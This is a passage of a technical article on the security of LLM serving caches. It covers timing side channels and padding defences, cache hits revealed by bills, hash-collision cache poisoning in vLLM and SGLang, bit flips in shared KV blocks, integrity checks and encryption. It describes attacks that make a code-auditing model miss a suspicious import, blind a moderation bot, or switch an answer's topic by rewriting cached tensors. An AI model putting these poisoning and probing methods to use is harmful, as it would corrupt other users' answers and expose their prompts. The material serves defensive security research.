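Yan and Zhang also trained classifiers on repeated timings to simulate an attacker who knows all of Mirage's rules and settings. With 20 timings per guess, the AUC was 0.96 on an unprotected server and 0.53 with Mirage. Other classifiers also used the gaps between later tokens. On Llama, these gaps alone gave an AUC of 0.90 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage, so padding only the first token would not have been enough.

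The authors estimate from the AUC of 0.53 that a padded probe reveals at most 0.06 bits, so learning one bit takes about 17 probes. DeepSeek's AUC reached 0.63 in the test with later tokens, for which the same calculation gives 0.26 bits per probe, or about four probes per bit. Both estimates are rough because the formula is meant for classification accuracy rather than AUC, and a better classifier might extract more information.

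#### The trial on semantic caches

In a semantic cache, Mirage counts the different subjects that someone asks about within a short time. A new question counts towards a known subject if the similarity between their embeddings is above 0.80. Yan and Zhang tested this on 40 medical topics, using real embeddings but simulated response times.

| Attacker's task | Random guessing | No defence | Mirage |
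|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether someone asked about a topic | 50% | 99% | 47–54% |
| Pick the topic from 10 | 10% | 96–99% | 4–13% |
| Pick the topic from 40 | 2.5% | 54–62% | 1–3% |

Mirage did not delay any of the harmless questions in the test. But it starts padding only after a user has asked about at least four subjects in quick succession, so an attacker interested in one topic would not trigger it. Yan and Zhang did not test a production cache.

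### Labels, accounts and short secrets

Mirage protects only the prefixes the operator has marked as sensitive. The prototype marks them using a word list that includes census names and medical conditions. The test prompts also contained census names and medical conditions, so the tests could show little about how often such a list misses a secret. The authors recommend treating every prompt on a private service as sensitive and exempting only templates known to be public.

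That would delay many ordinary users. By Mirage's rules, a user's second question under the same system prompt and every turn of a conversation are new continuations. Once padding starts, the reply takes as long as a miss on the entire prompt. In the earlier chat example with 3,000 tokens of history, Mirage would add about 165 ms plus its safety margin, while isolation adds no delay because the user can reuse their own entries.

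In a stress test where all users shared one score, Mirage padded 93% of legitimate requests, which raised their TTFT from 25 to 87 ms. In a simulation where each user had a separate score, it padded none. However, separate scores give every account one unpadded guess. Anonymous visitors share a single score, but that doesn't stop an attacker who registers 100 accounts. With 100 unpadded guesses, the attacker could test every name on a list of 100 patients, or 1% of the 10,000 account numbers that might remain possible once the branch prefix is known.

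An operator can set the threshold to zero so that even the first request gets padding. Every user then waits as though nothing were cached. On the small Qwen model, this raised the time for a harmless hit from 44 to 476 ms.

For a secret with few possible values, one free guess can be enough. Yan and Zhang estimate the chance of success as the number of free guesses times the probability of the likeliest value. This leaves out what a miss reveals. If there are M equally likely values, the first guess is right with a probability of 1/M. After a miss, the attacker can rule out that value and pick one of the others, so the total is:

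1/M + (M − 1)/M × 1/(M − 1) = 2/M

An attacker would therefore identify one of four diagnoses half the time, and a yes-or-no answer every time.

An attacker could also wait between guesses. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, this gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 0.51% for random guessing. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because other traffic would evict the victim's entry in the meantime. But how long an entry lasts depends on the service. OpenAI now sells a minimum cache lifetime of 12 hours, although it guarantees only the discount for that time, not faster replies.

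With a threshold of exactly 1, the next new guess triggers padding if any of the old score remains, so waiting a few minutes doesn't help. The paper nevertheless describes the default as allowing one free guess per waiting period. That would be true of a threshold of 1.5, which would give each account about 200 free guesses in 12 hours.

### Requests queued behind a hidden hit

Mirage delays the reply to a hit but doesn't change the GPU's schedule, so requests waiting behind the hit still start sooner. If an attacker fills those requests with unrelated text, Mirage doesn't delay their replies because they don't fall under the sensitive prefix. Yan and Zhang tested what attackers can learn from the replies to their probes, not from other requests in the queue.

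Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but they tested an ideal version of this kind of defence, in which the probe itself looks exactly like a miss. Requests queued behind the probe still revealed the hit, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Both engines handled requests in order of arrival, whereas Yan and Zhang's server put the longest match first. The exact size of the leak in Mirage is therefore unknown, but nothing in the design prevents it.

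To hide a hit completely, a service would also have to hide the hit's effect on every later request. Sun and Xiao describe how one engine could do this in principle. The engine would run a simulated scheduler alongside the real one, and the simulation would count every hit on another tenant's entry as a miss. The engine would then release each reply, error message and bill at the time set by the simulation. Tenants would not benefit from each other's entries, but the provider would get idle GPU time, which can save energy.

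The provider also has to add a safety margin, because it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. These margins add up whether or not any hits occur. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a server continuously busy with prefill, the accumulated margins cancel out the time saved by one 1,024-token hit after 0.4 to 50 seconds. Margins that are too small also leak information about hits. In a test with fixed deadlines and a 2% margin, the attacker's advantage was 0.55, because the GPU ran faster after the idle time left by a hit.

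### Cache hits in usage reports and bills

Delaying replies does not hide cache hits if the service also reports how many tokens it read from the cache, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic also reports how many tokens it wrote to the cache.

Users can also tell a hit from a miss by the price, without averaging timings. OpenAI charges 5% or 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens on its newer models. Anthropic charges 10% as standard and as little as 2.5% on some recent models. Both companies charge 125% of the normal price to write to the cache for the shortest lifetime. At the standard rates, a 4,096-token prefix therefore costs as much as 5,120 ordinary tokens to store and about 410 to read later.

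In late 2025, Fahey compared usage reports and timing as signals of cache hits by sending 4,096-token prompts through separate OpenRouter accounts. With Groq as the provider, the usage reports showed hits on the other account's text in 100% of cases, but the timing difference was too small to pass the study's strict test. With Fireworks, only the timing revealed hits between accounts. Fahey found no sharing between accounts when using the providers directly or when each OpenRouter user supplied their own provider key.

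The reports are harmless as long as only one tenant can use the cache, but an application may serve many users under one account. OpenAI recommends giving each user a separate prompt_cache_key, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing". Fahey had described the key as a routing hint that could not guarantee isolation, but OpenAI now says that the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests.

For newer models, OpenAI describes the benefit of using different keys mainly as "separate cache accounting", meaning separate token counts and bills. It does not promise that a request with a different key will take as long as a miss. Developers who rely on these keys for privacy should therefore test the timing too.

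A provider that lets tenants share a cache could report and discount only the tokens that the same tenant had sent before. Customers would then pay full price for text that the provider took from another tenant's entry. Hiding the token count but keeping the discount would not be enough, because an attacker could send a probe from a new account and check the remaining credit. Sun and colleagues write that response headers and quotas can also reveal hits. A quota that excluded cached tokens would reveal a hit as a discount does, but OpenAI counts cached tokens in full towards its token limits.

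## Making cache keys that cannot be made to collide

The defences described so far control who can hit a cache entry and what a hit reveals, but they assume that a hit returns the right state. If two different inputs get the same key, the engine answers one of them using tensors it computed for the other. An attacker who can cause such a collision needs only ordinary requests to change the answers other people receive.

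### What happens after a wrong match

If block 2 of an attacker's prompt has the same key as block 2 of a victim's later prompt, the engine loads the attacker's tensors for the victim's block and skips prefill for those 16 tokens. The model never processes the victim's block 2 and continues as though the attacker's text were in its place.

The error then spreads to block 3, which the engine computes from the wrong state and stores under h_3. This is also the correct key for that block, because h_3 depends only on h_2 and the tokens in block 3. Anyone who later sends the same prompt can hit both wrong blocks.

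*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) tested this on vLLM 0.6.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Finding a collision took about 30 minutes on two CPU cores and cost about $0.05, and the planted entry then matched every time. A model auditing code flagged a suspicious import when it processed the file normally, but missed it once the cache held a harmless file with the same key. In another test, a block had the same key as an earlier block of the same prompt, so the model overlooked the later block's content entirely.

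With images, a hash collision makes the model work from the wrong picture. A moderation bot correctly found a dog in a photo. The researchers then cleared the cache and sent a different image with the same hash, and when they sent the dog photo again, the bot found no dog in it.

Even a small amount of wrong cached state can make a model less accurate. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model label reviews while reusing tensors computed under a different adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour. When a quarter of the cached prefix, 33 tokens, came from the other adapter, accuracy fell from 92% to 76%. Larger shares did not lower it further.

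### Four rules for a safe key

Wu, Ying and colleagues describe how a cache makes a key k as follows:

k = H(S(d, m), id)

S is serialisation, the step that turns the input into a string of bytes. It covers the data d, such as an image's pixels, and the metadata m, such as its width. H is the hash function, and id is the tenant's namespace. From this the paper derives four design rules:

1. Sound serialisation: two inputs may produce the same bytes only if they are equivalent.
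2. Separate namespaces: different tenants must get different keys, even for the same input.
3. Collision-resistant hashing: the chance that two different byte strings have the same hash must be negligible.
4. Safe retrieval: the cache may return a value only if the match satisfies the other rules.

No hash function can correct a serialisation mistake, because serialisation happens before hashing. The second rule depends on the third because vLLM keeps every tenant's blocks in one table. A salt changes a tenant's keys, but they can still collide with another tenant's keys.

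For caches that need an exact match, an engine could make the fourth rule much stronger by comparing the stored input with the new one after each match. *Hashrope* (2026), which describes a data structure for managing LLM contexts, points out that this check gives the right answer whatever an attacker does, and takes time proportional to the length of the prefix. The check has to cover the whole prefix, because two prompts with different beginnings can contain the same 16 tokens in block 3. Storing the tokens takes little memory, since a block's tokens need 64 bytes at four bytes each, compared with the 0.875 MB of tensors per block that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2-7B.

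SGLang's radix tree already compares the tokens themselves on the way down, so its text cache has no hash to attack.

### Which engines used fast hashes

Fast, non-cryptographic hashes spread ordinary data evenly over the possible values, but they do little to stop someone from finding collisions on purpose. Wu, Ying and colleagues found these hashes in six of the seven serving frameworks with prefix caches that they surveyed.

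| Framework | Matching of text in the survey | Open to collisions | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | yes | SHA-256 by default since 0.11 |
| AIBrix | xxHash | yes | random seed since 0.3.0 |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | yes | flaw confirmed, no fix reported |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | yes | flaw confirmed, no fix reported |
| Text Generation Inference | xxHash | yes | none reported |
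| TensorRT-LLM | a hash similar to FNV | no | none reported |
| SGLang | compares tokens | no | none needed |

The paper does not explain why TensorRT-LLM is safe despite its fast hash. It may compare the tokens after a hash match, in which case the choice of hash would affect only speed. Operators of LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Text Generation Inference should check which hash their version uses before letting tenants share a cache.

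### A secret random seed

vLLM's early keys were unpredictable only by accident. Python's built-in hash adds a random value when it hashes text, but not when it hashes whole numbers, and token IDs are whole numbers. The one unpredictable ingredient was a placeholder called None, which stood in for the missing previous hash in block 0. Up to Python 3.11, the hash of None came from its memory address, which usually changes each time a program starts. Python 3.12 replaced it with a constant. From then on, the same prompt had the same keys on every such server, and an attacker could look for collisions without contacting any of them.

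OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-25183), rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by starting every chain from a random value that changes at each launch, which adds no work per request.

An attacker who doesn't know the seed can only send prompts and hope for a match. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate how many that would take for a cache of 50,000 prompts with 400 tokens each. Every prompt has 25 blocks, so the cache holds 1.25 million keys, each 64 bits long:

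prompts needed = 2^64 / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 5.9 × 10^11

The paper rounds this up to 2^40, or 1.1 × 10^12, and estimates the cost at about $88 million. Without the rounding, the cost would be about half that. The attacker would still only have hit a random entry, and hitting one particular block would take 1.25 million times as many prompts.

A seed does not prevent accidental collisions. The advisory estimates one per trillion requests, so a service with a billion requests a day could expect one about every three years.

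Protection against deliberate collisions lasts only as long as the seed stays secret. Servers that share a cache need the same seed, so the operator has to choose one and distribute it. Copying a fixed value from a public configuration file would make the keys predictable again. kexinoh (2025), in *Submit #509958*, proposed a secret seed for AIBrix, which manages clusters of model servers. According to GCVE (2025), version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw. The flaw is in the gateway's index of cached prefixes, so a collision may only send a request to the wrong server, as long as the engine behind it does its own matching.

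Attackers may also be able to work out a seed from the keys. *Hashrope* uses a simple fingerprint whose secret is a single number, and the fingerprint of a known two-byte string is enough to reveal it. Python's hash works differently but is also reversible. An operator who relies on a seed should therefore keep cache keys out of logs and the names of stored files. A seed also doesn't help against inputs that collide under every seed, which fast hashes aren't designed to rule out.

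### What SHA-256 adds and costs

With SHA-256, the keys do not have to be secret. Finding any two inputs with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, and matching one particular stored key takes about 2^255. At a trillion attempts per second, even the easier task would take about 10^19 years. Accidental collisions are just as unlikely.

vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3 and made it the default in 0.11, so servers on the versions in between relied on the random seed unless the operator had changed the setting. Operators can still choose a 128-bit xxHash for speed, though vLLM warns against the risk in multi-tenant services. The longer hash makes accidents very unlikely, but it does not offer the same protection against deliberate collisions.

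SHA-256 is much slower than the old hash, but hashing is a very small part of the work. On vLLM's forum, the thread *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache* includes these timings for 50,000 tokens in blocks of 16:

| Processor | Old hash | SHA-256 | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 | 0.68 ms | 3.58 ms | 58 ns |
| Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz | 1.53 ms | 7.78 ms | 125 ns |

SHA-256 took about five times as long in both cases, and 12 times as long in another benchmark in the thread. Wu, Ying and colleagues reported a tenfold difference. Nearly half of the extra time in the table was spent converting the tokens to bytes, not on SHA-256 itself.

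vLLM documents an overhead of 100 to 200 ns per token for the optional version. Prefill took about 55,000 ns per token in Addagada's A100 test, so the better hash adds less than 0.4% to prefill time. The engine also has to hash tokens that it then finds in the cache. For Addagada's 2,119-token prefix, that adds 0.2 to 0.4 ms to a reply that takes 32.8 ms, or about 1%. The added time is worth accepting for a service with more than one tenant.

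The default serialisation can produce different bytes under different versions of Python or vLLM. Two servers may then fail to reuse each other's entries, but this does not cause wrong matches. vLLM recommends the sha256_cbor option for keys that have to be the same everywhere.

### Including everything that distinguishes two inputs

For images, vLLM defaults to BLAKE3, also a cryptographic hash. The moderation bot still failed because vLLM hashed only the raw pixel values. A list of 3,000 pixels can form an image 30 pixels wide and 100 high, or one 100 wide and 30 high, and both get the same hash. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) gives the same example. An attacker did not need to search for collisions, so the attack took almost no effort. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722*, the flaw affects versions from 0.7.0, and vLLM patched it in 0.9.0.

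Colour caused a similar problem. In some image formats, each pixel is a number that refers to a colour in a separate list, called a palette. Two images with identical pixel data can therefore look different if their palettes differ.

vLLM now converts each image to RGBA, a format in which every pixel has its own values for red, green, blue and transparency. It then hashes the result together with the image's dimensions. For videos and tensors, it includes the shape of the data, meaning the length of each dimension. Wu, Ying and colleagues write that two images with the same hash should then look the same, and that TensorRT-LLM has adopted the same method in full. Audio was less of a risk because vLLM loads it as a single list of values, which has only one possible shape.

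The paper also counts some tokenizers as violating the first rule because they replace every unknown character with the same token. This is harmless for a prefix cache, because two texts that differ only in those characters give the model identical tokens and so produce the same tensors.

A cache key has to cover more than an image's shape and colour. VulDB's *Submit #831438*, a report on SGLang 0.5.11, lists omissions from the hash that SGLang uses to reuse image embeddings, the model's internal representations of images. These include the shape and number format of the data, the boundaries between tensors, the version of the image processor and the tenant. The official record, OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026), describes the flaw as a low-severity denial of service that requires local access. That seems to understate the report's concern about whether embeddings can safely be reused across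 requests and tenants.

Joining several fields into one cache key can make different inputs collide. For example, the adapter name "ab" and the salt "c" join to form "abc", as do "a" and "bc". Writing each field's length before it prevents this, because the results are then "2:ab1:c" and "1:a2:bc".

### Strong hashes that later code cuts short

A cache that keeps only part of a strong hash loses most of the protection the full hash provides. The table shows how many different images a cache can hold before the chance that any two share a hash reaches one half, assuming hash values are evenly spread.

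| Bits kept | Possible values | Images for an even chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | about 300 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 39,000 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 5 billion |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 | about 4 × 10^38 |

The prefix cache can reuse the wrong image only if the text before the image also matches. Such matches are common in applications that put each user's photo right after the same instructions.

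SGLang puts a number derived from the image hash into the token sequence. To make the number fit, SGLang reduced SHA-256 to 30 bits, so matching a particular image takes only about a billion attempts. SGLang later added a separate cache for processed images that keeps 64 bits, but Wu, Ying and colleagues produced a collision in that cache too. For images already in GPU memory, SGLang used a simplified xxHash, which is even weaker.

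The prefix key still seems to be this short. NVIDIA's *SGLang Multimodal*, which covers Dynamo with SGLang 0.5.21, gives a formula that keeps 30 bits of each image or video hash. In this setup, Dynamo's frontend computes the hash and SGLang accepts it. Operators should make sure clients cannot supply the hash, since a false one would cause a wrong match however strong the hash function is.

When used with vLLM, LMCache cut the image hash even shorter, to 16 bits. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026) warns that this can poison cache entries and lists versions up to 0.4.6 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) extends the range to 0.5.4 and gives 0.5.5 as the fixed version, so a vulnerability scanner that uses only the first notice would miss the vulnerable versions from 0.4.7 to 0.5.4.

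### Keys in storage shared between servers

An engine whose own keys are sound can still load the wrong tensors from storage that several servers share. Song, Cao and colleagues audited three connectors that link vLLM to such storage: LMCache's, a filesystem connector and one for Mooncake. All three built their keys from the tokens and a few details about the model, but left out the adapter, the salt, and the version and precision of the model's weights.

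Reusing the wrong cached tensors can cause errors even without an attacker. A model's accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94% to 64% when it reused tensors computed with another adapter that had the opposite labelling policy. Reusing tensors computed at a different weight precision changed the wording of many answers but did not significantly reduce accuracy.

The missing salt also reopened the timing side channel. On vLLM 0.9.2 with LMCache, an attacker with a different salt or none could pick a victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time. LMCache's documentation now describes the salt as part of each entry's identity, so operators should test the versions they have installed. SGLang 0.5.20 kept salted requests apart in both the engine and the shared storage, while 0.5.8.post1 did not.

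The proposed fix adds all the missing details to the key, puts each field's length before it, and uses the same key for storing and looking up entries. In the tests, it stopped the wrong matches and changed cache-hit time by at most 0.34 ms, less than the normal variation between runs.

The details in a cache key have to identify what the server loaded. SGLang 0.5.20 identified some adapters by name and path, so replacing the files in place left the key unchanged and the server reused tensors from the old adapter. The fix for SGLang hashes the adapter's contents. The fix for vLLM uses the adapter's name, so operators should give each new version of an adapter a new name.

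### When tenant salts also prevent collisions

With a fast hash, a secret salt for each tenant works like a separate seed. The attacker cannot calculate the victim's keys, so does not know which keys to match. But this protection has several gaps.

| Situation | Does a per-tenant salt prevent the wrong match? |
|---|---|
| Fast hash, different secret salts | yes, if deliberate; accidents remain possible |
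| Fast hash, salts that others can guess | no |
| Two images with the same image hash, different salts | yes, in the prefix cache |
| Two images with the same image hash, same salt | no |
| Image cache or shared storage that ignores the salt | no |
| Common text before a boundary salt | no |

A user ID can be an adequate salt for privacy if the gateway sets it and the hash is strong. With a fast hash and no other secret in the key, an attacker who knows the ID can calculate the victim's keys and look for a collision from a different namespace.

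Salts do not help a moderation service that checks everyone's posts under one account. A harmless image and a harmful one share a namespace, so only sound serialisation and a full-length hash can prevent their cache keys from colliding.

Boundary salting makes a strong hash more important, because it leaves the common preamble unsalted. If an attacker can write complete prompts and the engine uses a fast hash with a known seed, one planted entry could affect every tenant who uses that preamble. SHA-256 prevents this while still letting tenants share the preamble's cache entries.

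## Checking and protecting the stored tensors

A sound key ensures that a lookup finds the right entry, but the tensors in that entry may have changed since the engine computed them. A memory fault can flip a bit, a software bug can overwrite the wrong block, and someone with access to memory or storage can deliberately replace the contents. vLLM keeps one copy of a shared block in GPU memory, so one damaged block can affect every request that reuses it, though giving each tenant a separate salt limits the damage to a single tenant.

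### What one flipped bit does

Serving engines usually store KV tensors in BF16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured what happens when one of these bits changes. They sent batches of requests to Qwen3-8B running on vLLM and recorded its answers. The requests had the same 103-token system prompt, which filled six shared blocks. They then flipped one bit at a random place in the value tensors of those blocks and sent the requests again. The model always chose its most likely next token, and 60 trials without a flip gave identical answers, so any difference came from the flip.

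The table shows some of the results, with 150 trials for each bit.

| Flipped bit | Requests with a changed answer | Trials with incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 20% | none |
| Highest fraction bit | 43% | none |
| Sign | 46% | none |
| Second- and third-highest exponent bits | 54% and 57% | 24 each |
| Highest exponent bit | 92% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of trials produced incoherent text. The answers stayed fluent but differed in places, for example giving "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as the name of an atom. An operator can detect repetitive nonsense automatically, but has no reference answer to check a plausible one against.

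The damage does not fade with use. In 240 further runs on Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests in a row. The share of changed answers stayed about the same throughout, so the total grew in proportion to the number of requests:

changed answers ≈ r × N

N is the number of requests that reuse the block, and r is the share of answers that the flip changes. For Qwen3-8B, r was 0.32 for the lowest fraction bit and 0.91 for the highest exponent bit. If a system prompt stays in the cache for 10,000 requests, even a flip in the lowest fraction bit could change about 3,200 answers. Requests with a different prefix gave the same answers as before in all 120 trials that included them.

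In these figures, an answer counts as changed if a single word differs, and the study did not test whether the answers became less accurate. It also assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, works on some GPUs, but nobody has shown that it can hit a particular shared prefix block. Ordinary memory errors could do the same damage without an attacker. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, but many GPUs with GDDR memory have it turned off by default, and three or more flips in the same memory word can defeat it.

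### Checking a digest on every hit

Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote a patch of about 100 lines that makes vLLM check each block before reusing it:

1. When a block is complete, the engine copies its tensors from all layers to the CPU and computes their SHA-256 digest.
2. It stores the digest in CPU memory with its other records about the block.
3. On every hit, it computes the digest again and compares the two.
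4. If they differ, it discards the block and recomputes the tensors from the prompt.

The patch detected all 120 bit flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. With the patch, a flip can affect at most one batch of requests, however long the block would have stayed in the cache. Two short gaps remain, because a bit can flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block, and a request can hit a new block before its digest is ready.

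vLLM generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that the authors attribute to noise. But this test could hardly have revealed a cost. A block takes up 2.25 MiB for Qwen3-8B, so the six shared blocks hold about 14 MB. If a processor core hashes 2 GB per second, checking them takes 7 ms, while an answer of 128 tokens took about nine seconds. The CPU and GPU of the test machine also share their memory, whereas most servers would have to copy the tensors from one to the other. Yamamoto and Matsuura themselves call their result a lower bound.

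The delay from hashing would be much more noticeable with a long prefix. The 2,119-token prefix that Addagada timed on an A100 fills 132 blocks, or about 116 MB for that model. Hashing them at 2 GB per second would take about 58 ms, half of the time the cache saves, and would raise the time to first token on a hit from 33 to about 91 ms.

A faster, non-cryptographic checksum is enough for random faults, because they aren't designed to evade it. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the copying. An engine could check only every hundredth hit, which would cut the overhead to about a hundredth but let roughly a hundred requests use a damaged block. It could also recompute popular blocks at fixed intervals without checking them, which would limit how long any damage lasts.

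The researchers sent their patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. That seems reasonable for Rowhammer, but the check may still be worth having for ordinary faults.

### Finding bugs that damage blocks

A matching digest shows only that the tensors have not changed since the engine computed the digest. If a bug put the wrong tensors in the block before then, the digest will still match on every hit.

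Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGUARD*, describe a tool that finds such bugs in vLLM and SGLang. For each block, KVGuard records which requests may read or write it, and which token positions the engine has filled since it last assigned the block. It uses these records for five checks:

| When | What KVGuard checks |
|---|---|
| The engine assigns, shares or frees a block | whether the block's current users allow this |
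| The CPU lists a request's blocks | whether the request may use every block on the list |
| The engine copies the list to the GPU | whether the two lists match |
| The GPU looks up a block | whether it uses a valid entry from the right request's list |
| The GPU reads or writes tensors | whether the request has permission, and whether the engine has filled the position it reads |

One vLLM bug moved a request's write position back into a shared block. For example, if two prompts begin with "It is", one request can write the tensors for "job" over those for "is". Every later request that reuses the prefix then reads the wrong word. Another bug loaded only one of two blocks from CPU memory but treated both as loaded, so the model read whatever the other block already held. General memory checkers miss both errors because the engine reserves the whole KV cache as a single region, and these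 reads and writes fall inside it.

KVGuard detected all 29 past bugs collected from vLLM and SGLang, and reported nothing on the corrected versions. It also found eight new bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, with no false alarms. Most of the past bugs caused no visible symptoms when reproduced, so comparing answers would not have revealed them. In one case, however, 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the corrected version. The perfect detection rate applies only to the kinds of bugs KVGuard looks for, which exclude key collisions.

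KVGuard also covers transfers to CPU memory and to other servers. It treats sending a block as a read and receiving it as a write, and both sides must hold their blocks until the transfer finishes. The sender reports how many entries it wrote, because the receiver cannot otherwise distinguish a partial delivery from a complete one. This check exposed a new SGLang bug that freed the blocks of a cancelled request while another server was still reading them. But KVGuard does not examine the tensor values, so it would not detect a bit that flipped during the transfer.

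KVGuard's slowdown depends heavily on the model. It increased the average time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, each token took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long, because the checks took about as much time as the model itself. With prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the small model was up to 7.6 times slower on vLLM and 10.8 times slower on SGLang. In a test on vLLM, KVGuard made the small model 2.1 times slower, while NVIDIA's general memory checker made it 116 times slower.

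The authors therefore recommend KVGuard for development and for investigating incidents, not as permanent protection. A large service could also run it on a few production servers, since a single report is enough to reveal a bug that affects all of them.

### When an intruder can rewrite the cache

An intruder who can write to the cache can sometimes switch a model's answer to a different topic, as well as introduce random errors. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) had Qwen3 models explain how to make espresso and, partway through the answer, replaced part of the cache with tensors from an explanation of the life cycle of stars. They left the user's prompt unchanged. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 runs, sometimes only after several hundred more tokens about coffee.

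In all 64 successful runs, the researchers had replaced the tensors in every layer. The total number of runs suggests that they did this in a third of them, which would make the success rate for full replacement about 59%. They tried only one pair of topics, so other topics could give quite different rates.

Whether a digest would stop such an intruder depends on where the service keeps it. In the vLLM patch, the digest is in CPU memory, so someone who can only change GPU memory cannot alter it. If a storage system keeps the digest in the same file as the tensors, anyone who can replace the file can also compute a matching digest, because SHA-256 uses no secret key.

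A keyed authentication code prevents this:

digest = H(T)

code = HMAC(K, m, T)

The code is an HMAC of the tensors (T) and a description of the entry (m), computed with a secret key (K) that only the servers know. An intruder without K cannot produce a valid code for altered tensors. Addagada also uses an HMAC, but to derive each tenant's salt, so that HMAC does not protect the contents of an entry.

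Leaving out the description would let an intruder move valid entries around. For example, if a model had processed a harmless file and a malicious one, the intruder could copy the harmless file's tensors and their valid code over those of the malicious file, and the check would pass. The description should therefore include the tenant, the model version, any adapter, the whole prefix, the block's position and the number format. A complete cache key, like the one Song, Cao and colleagues propose for shared storage, already contains most of this.

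| Event | Digest stored with the tensors | Code over the tensors only | Code over the tensors and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in storage | detected | detected | detected |
| An intruder replaces the tensors and the digest or code | missed | detected | detected |
| An intruder swaps two valid entries | missed | missed | detected |
| The engine stored the wrong tensors to begin with | missed | missed | missed |
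| An intruder controls a server that has the key | missed | missed | missed |

An intruder could also put back an old copy of the same entry. This usually does no harm in a prefix cache, because the same prefix and model version give the same tensors. But it could restore data that a tenant had asked the service to delete, so the service should also change the key or include a version number in the description.

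### Tests on tensors passed between agents

Some experimental systems let one AI agent send its KV tensors to another instead of writing text. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) protects these transfers with an HMAC that covers the sender, the session, the model, a description of the tensors and their SHA-256 digest. Beheshti and Xu (2026) report in *KVMARK* that this check accepted all 774 genuine transfers and rejected all 295 altered ones.

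After a failed check, the receiving agent could ignore the sender or fall back on a short text from it. In one test, the agent answered 34% of questions exactly correctly when it ignored the sender and 19% when it used the text, but in another test the two options did about equally well. With a prefix cache, the server has a better option because it still has the prompt and can recompute the tensors.

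An HMAC check still passes when a sender computes harmful tensors and signs them with its own valid key. Beheshti and Xu try to reduce this risk with a watermark, a pattern of small changes to the tensors that depends on a secret key. The verifier recognised the watermark in all 1,500 genuine transfers and never found it when using a wrong key. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by no more than two percentage points, which is within sampling error.

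However, the watermark is a much looser check than an HMAC. Genuine transfers scored at least 0.291 and the pass mark is 0.01, so tensors could lose most of their watermark and still pass. Comparing the scores of individual layers gives a stricter test. A compromised agent can also apply its own watermark to altered tensors, which the paper describes as a problem only partly solved.

### Keeping stored tensors confidential

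An authentication code does not stop anyone from reading the tensors. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shadow in the Cache* that someone with the model's weights can reconstruct a prompt from its KV tensors almost perfectly. A stored cache is therefore as sensitive as the prompts.

Their defence, KV-Cloak, scrambles each block before the server stores or sends it:

stored block = S × P × (K + A) × M

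K is the block's key array, with one row per token, and the value array is scrambled in the same way. S and M are secret matrices. P puts the rows in a random order that changes with every block, and A is a secret marker that lets the server undo the scrambling without storing P. The server does not have to restore the original order, because the key vectors already contain the tokens' positions. It can also build M into the model's weights in advance to reduce the work per request.

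KV-Cloak has almost no effect on answers because the server can reverse the scrambling. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were the same with and without it for all six models compared. Scores on SQuAD, a reading test, differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Protecting the cache took 15.4 ms per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 ms for ordinary AES encryption in the same test and 3,439 ms for computing the tensors.

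The protection is much weaker than Luo and colleagues claimed. They argued that an attacker would have to try every possible order of the rows, about 2 × 10^13 for a block of 16 tokens. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, showed that this is unnecessary if the attacker can read the protected cache and send requests that use the same secrets as the victim's. They recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, though not the order of the tokens within each block. KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the flaw on November 17, 2026.

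After Yi and colleagues replaced all the secrets, the attacker could use what it had already learned to recover only 0.4% of the tokens. Giving each tenant separate secrets should therefore stop one tenant's requests from exposing another's, but nobody has shown that KV-Cloak would then be secure. KV-Cloak also has no authentication code, so the server would unscramble an altered block without detecting the change.

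### Encrypting and authenticating the same block

Yi and colleagues propose a replacement called VeilKV, which encrypts the tensors with AES and then computes a keyed code over the result. The code covers the model, the prefix, the layer, the block's position and the number format. For private blocks, it also covers the owner and the request. Each code includes the one before it, so an intruder cannot combine blocks from different prompts. Tenants can still share a public prefix, which the system stores only once.

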